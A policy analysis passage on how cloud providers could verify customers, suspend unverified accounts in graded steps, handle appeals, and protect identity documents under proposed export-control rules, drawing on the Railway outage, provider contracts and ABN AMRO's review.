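A mistaken suspension at Google Cloud shows how much damage this can do. On May 19, 2026, Google suspended Railway, which hosts software for about 3 million users. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says the suspension was incorrect and came from an automated action that affected many accounts, with no individual warning. Railway regained its account about ten minutes after finding the cause, but its service was down for around eight hours because disks, machines and networking each had to recover separately. Software that Railway ran on AWS and its own servers also became unreachable because the system for locating it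 was hosted at Google. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), users couldn't access their backups during the outage, and Google never explained the suspension publicly.

Nothing suggests this was an identity check. But a suspension after a failed check would stop the same machines, and reversing the suspension wouldn't restore them immediately.

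A customer can fail a check because it never saw the request, its documents don't match, it refuses to answer or it sent a forgery. These call for different responses. A customer that proves it has a parent company in Shanghai has passed the identity check, but the provider then has to work out whether serving that customer requires an export license.

### What the 2024 proposal would have required

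The Bureau of Industry and Security left most of the details to providers. Each provider's written program would have needed procedures for customers and beneficial owners it couldn't identify. The procedures would have had to cover when to refuse an account, how a customer could use one while checks continued (with restricted permissions or closer monitoring, for example), and when to close it. They would also have had to cover redress for legitimate customers who failed the check and for people whose stolen details a fraudster had used to open an account.

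The rules on using an account while checks are under way fit existing accounts best, since new foreign customers would have had to pass verification first. The bureau set no deadlines for these steps.

The proposed rule also didn't clearly require closure. A summary on JD Supra lists closing the account as the step to take when verification fails, but the proposed text also allowed other measures, such as additional monitoring. The reporting form was stricter. Providers would have had to enter the date on which they would shut down each unverified foreign account and explain how they would stop the customer from opening another. A provider that planned to keep monitoring an account indefinitely would have had no date to enter. Monitoring is probably enough for a small website without accelerators, and a final rule should explicitly allow it.

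India's rules already put existing accounts at risk. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* explains that AWS must validate a customer's identity before granting "new or continued access". Customers who change the name or address used for verification may have to verify again. This gives them a reason to leave an old address on file, so a provider should let them correct small details without risking their service.

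### What current contracts allow

AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 allows it to suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if the customer's use could be fraudulent, create a security risk or expose AWS to liability. If the customer hasn't fixed the problem after 30 days of suspension, AWS can end the contract at once. The agreement doesn't mention unanswered identity requests, but a provider with a legal duty to verify customers could probably rely on the liability clause.

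A customer that can't be verified, even if it only missed an email, could have less time to retrieve its data than one that AWS drops for commercial reasons. AWS can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills. The second 30 days aren't guaranteed when AWS ends the contract for cause or to comply with the law.

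Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe a similarly abrupt suspension but a slower path to deletion. When Google suspends a project for breaking its terms, running work stops and the owner loses access, but gets an email explaining how to appeal. Google marks the project for deletion after nine months. If Google suspends a billing account, for example over suspected fraud, the customer may be able to restore it by submitting documents.

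Microsoft's terms, as of early 2025, are the best model of the three. When a customer breaks the acceptable-use policy, Microsoft promises to suspend services "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. A rule for cloud providers could apply both limits when a customer fails an identity check.

Google has tried to prevent wrongful suspensions before. Google Cloud's *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018) announced changes that, according to 9to5Google, included a second human review before some suspensions. It isn't clear whether that policy still applied in 2026 or covered Railway. A regulator that wants a person to approve each suspension should write that into the rule.

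### A graded sequence

Suppose Harrow Creek's provider asks the company to confirm its owners and gets no reply. The schedule below starts with steps that don't interrupt live work. The dates are a proposal and don't come from any current rule.

| Day | Step | Reason | Effect on Harrow Creek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice by email to two contacts, and inside the account | One contact may have left | None |
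| 14 | Reminder by phone and by letter to the registered office | Email itself may be the problem | None |
| 30 | Freeze on new accelerators; quota cut to current use | Gives the customer a reason to answer | Can't expand, but scans continue |
| 60 | Limit on existing accelerators to what the declared work needs | Leaves less capacity for a hidden user | Keeps 80 chips at night instead of 200 |
| 90 | Suspension of accelerators; stored data stays readable | Ends the use that the provider can't account for | Scan reading stops |
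| 120 | Closure, with 60 days to retrieve data | Ends the relationship without destroying records | Must move elsewhere |

The freeze should be easy to build, because Google already offers something like it to resellers. According to Google Cloud, a reseller can suspend a customer so that it can't create new virtual machines but can still use and change its existing ones.

A customer may need much of the sixty days allowed for retrieval. It first has to find another provider, and copying two petabytes of scans (2 million gigabytes) then takes about 18 days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed.

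Two complaints on an AWS forum show why the early steps matter. In *Suspended AWS Account*, Subair (2026) wrote that a request for documents had gone to a spam folder, and that the resulting suspension had blocked client projects for around three days. In *AWS Account Suspended Despite Completing Verification Before Suspension*, a customer reported being suspended after sending the documents and regaining access after six days. A later request to that customer had also gone to spam. Both accounts are one-sided, and they don't show how common the problem is. A phone call might have prevented the first suspension, and pausing the deadline when the documents arrived might have prevented the second.

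To test the schedule on a larger scale, suppose 1,200 of 10,000 accelerator customers haven't answered by day 14. That 12% is roughly the British shortfall. Of the 1,200, 20 are hiding another user and will never answer. The rest are innocent, and the reminder, the freeze and the limit each bring replies from half of those who still haven't answered. These response rates are invented.

If the provider suspended everyone on day 14, it would interrupt 1,180 innocent customers to stop 20 hidden users, or 59 for each hidden user. If it waited until day 90, it would interrupt about 148, or about seven for each hidden user. The freeze may not prompt many replies from customers that don't want more chips. If it prompted none at all, waiting until day 90 would interrupt 295 innocent customers, still a quarter of the day-14 number.

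The drawback is that hidden users keep their chips for 76 more days. With 200 H100s running at a third of their peak speed, a customer that stalls for the full 90 days could perform at most about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than 3% of the estimated total for training GPT-4. With 2,000 chips, it could perform about 26% of that total, which is too much to allow a customer that won't say who owns it.

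The provider should therefore use a faster schedule for its 300 largest customers. It could refuse them new accelerators from the first day, limit their existing ones after a week and suspend those after two. That would cut the 2,000-chip customer's total computation to about 4% of what was used to train GPT-4. If 12% of the 300 didn't answer, the provider would have only 36 companies to telephone. A senior employee could extend the deadline when a suspension might endanger patients.

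### When to suspend at once

A provider is justified in suspending an account immediately if someone is using a stolen login for an attack. A forged document also justifies it, unless a dishonest employee whom the company would remove may have forged it. A customer's failure to reply isn't enough on its own. When suspension is justified, the provider should still stop as little as possible. If thieves start 600 extra machines in Harrow Creek's account, the provider can shut down those machines and block the stolen login while the original 200 chips keep reading scans.

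The law may also forbid further service, for example if the customer has come under sanctions. The provider then can't offer a gradual exit and may need government permission to return data. A blacklisting can have nearly the same effect, as when DayOne moved to drop Megaspeed's Malaysian unit.

The November 2026 export rule sometimes allows a smaller step. Suppose a Shenzhen company buys a Malaysian customer that rents 1,000 H100s. The data center could reduce the customer to 750 chips, just under the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, while applying for a license. This works only if the data center's service to other Chinese-owned companies doesn't push the total over the limit. The data center should also check with the bureau that the period above the limit before the cut wasn't a violation.

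### What went wrong at ABN AMRO

In August 2019 the Dutch central bank, DNB, ordered the bank ABN AMRO to review all five million of its private clients, according to Oman Observer's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to settle $575 million criminal probe*. ABN AMRO set aside an additional €114 million, Private Banker International reported. That is about €23 per client, but the full cost was surely higher. By the end of 2020, 3,800 full-time employees, one in five at the bank, worked on client checks of all kinds, according to ABN AMRO's *Accepted settlement offer in the anti-money laundering investigation in the Netherlands*.

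In April 2021 ABN AMRO paid €480 million to settle a criminal case over its earlier failures. It had not met key legal requirements for around 5.5 million mass-retail clients, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021). Prosecutors also faulted the bank for ending some client relationships too late or not at all, according to a longer document from the Openbaar Ministerie (the service's Dutch name).

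DNB later concluded, in its September 2022 report *From Recovery to Balance*, that Dutch banks could ask less of low-risk customers and concentrate more on high-risk ones.

ABN AMRO's remediation program was due to finish by the end of 2022, but problems with riskier customers continued. DNB (2026) fined the bank €8.5 million in July 2026 for weak monitoring of some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. The bank had often accepted customers' explanations without checking them, and had closed investigations even when essential information was missing. DNB illustrated this with five customer files, so the decision doesn't show how widespread the failures were, and it doesn't blame the mass review for them. Still, it shows that a bank can put thousands of people to work on its files and fail to follow up when a risky customer gives a poor answer. A cloud provider should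 probably count the difficult cases it has resolved as well as the reviews it has completed.

The penalties also encouraged banks to drop customers. ABN AMRO paid for keeping customers too long, and a bank rarely pays anything comparable for dropping one by mistake. In Britain, eight banks told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had closed about 140,000 small-business accounts in 2023, or 2.7% of the total. Their reasons included financial crime concerns and missing information, among others, so the figure is an upper limit on closures caused by failed reviews. It doesn't show how many of the businesses had done anything wrong.

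Britain now generally requires banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. The rule covers only contracts made since April 28, 2026, so the longest-standing customers, who may have the most to lose, don't get the longer notice. A cloud rule should protect old and new accounts equally.

### Appeals

A customer can't correct a mistake without knowing what it is, so the provider should say which document is missing or which details don't match, unless doing so would warn a suspected criminal. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal. European data protection law already gives individuals, but not companies, a right to human review of many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

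In late 2024, Google aimed to answer most appeals within two business days. That is a reasonable target, but a 2026 guide, *Navigating Google Cloud project suspensions and the appeals process*, warns that a second appeal in the same case can move a customer back in the queue. A customer whose business is offline will naturally write more than once. The provider should add the new message to the existing case and prioritize cases where live services have stopped.

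Compensation is a harder problem. Under its customer agreement, AWS isn't liable when its services are unavailable, and customers remain responsible for charges during a suspension, though AWS may choose not to bill them. If Harrow Creek had reserved its 200 chips at $4 an hour each, a wrongful six-day suspension could cost it about $115,000 in rent for chips it couldn't use, not counting any claims from hospitals. A rule could at least cancel those charges when the provider made the mistake. Making providers pay for every lost contract would go too far, because they would then hesitate to suspend dangerous customers.

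### Fake requests and leaked passports

Once a rule leads every cloud customer to expect an identity check, fraudsters can send fake requests, and real ones are easy to imitate. In a genuine message quoted in one of the forum threads, AWS asks the reader to click a link to contact support, as a fraudster would.

It is safer to send customers a message without links that tells them to log in as usual and look for the request there. AWS shows Indian customers their verification status in their account settings. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, put a banner in its customers' accounts before a deadline of December 31, 2022, according to its *Customer Validation Process for Indian Customers*.

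This doesn't help if the wrong person has the login. Someone who bought Harrow Creek's password could see the banner, send genuine papers for a new "owner" and turn a stolen account into a verified one. The provider should compare the answer with its old file and confirm any new owner with one of the founders it already knows. E2E Networks has a simpler weakness because, according to its *FAQs*, only one user per customer account has to complete validation. That proves the user's identity, but not who owns the company or whether the user has authority to speak for it.

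Identity documents collected for verification are also a target for attackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who broke into a contractor's system may have seen identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the documents to handle appeals about users' ages. An appeals process for cloud customers would also collect passports, often from people who had already failed one check.

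Providers can reduce this risk by keeping less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal would have accepted "a copy or description" of a document, so a provider could check a founder's passport, record its type, the date and the result, and delete the image. E2E says it keeps only enough data to prove that validation succeeded.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) points the same way. It protects people, not companies, so it covers the founder's passport but mostly not Harrow Creek's registration. It limits what a provider may collect and requires the provider to delete personal data that has served its purpose. Under the American proposal, the two-year retention period would have started only when an account closed or fell out of use. A customer checked at sign-up and every five years afterward would therefore have three sets of records on file by its eleventh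 year. Where GDPR applies, the provider would struggle to justify keeping three passport scans for that long. A short record of each check would be much easier to justify and would still show when the owners had changed.

### Customers of resellers

When a customer rents through a reseller, the provider may not know whom to contact. The reseller has the contract and the contact details, so it should normally send the notice, check the answers and impose the first limits. Contracts often work this way already. Under a clause collected in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS tells the reseller about a suspension, and the reseller alone is responsible for telling its customer. Outside emergencies, the deadline should run from the day the customer receives the notice, because otherwise a reseller that takes ten days to pass on a 14-day warning would leave the customer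 only four days to respond.

Under the 2024 proposal, American resellers would have counted as providers and run their own identification programs. An American provider that knew a foreign reseller hadn't fixed identified problems would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Ending the relationship with a reseller could punish the wrong companies. Suppose a reseller in Singapore has 400 customers and does nothing about one that won't name its owners. Dropping the reseller would also cut off the other 399. The provider could instead freeze that one customer's machines and stop the reseller from adding new customers until it cooperates. To do this, the provider has to be able to tell the reseller's customers apart, as Google can when each has its own billing account.

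If the reseller still refuses, the provider could offer the other customers direct contracts. At 1.7 hours per company check, verifying 399 of them would take about 680 hours, or roughly a month for four people. That would take all 30 days and leave customers no time to move, so those that pass should get a later deadline.

The provider has the least control over informal reselling. If Harrow Creek rents out 120 chips to other firms at night, those firms have no contract with the provider and may not know which company owns the machines. AWS's agreement forbids customers to resell its services, so AWS could treat the arrangement as a breach and suspend Harrow Creek. It would do less harm to give Harrow Creek a few days to identify the firms or end their access, and to cap its night-time use at 80 chips in the meantime.
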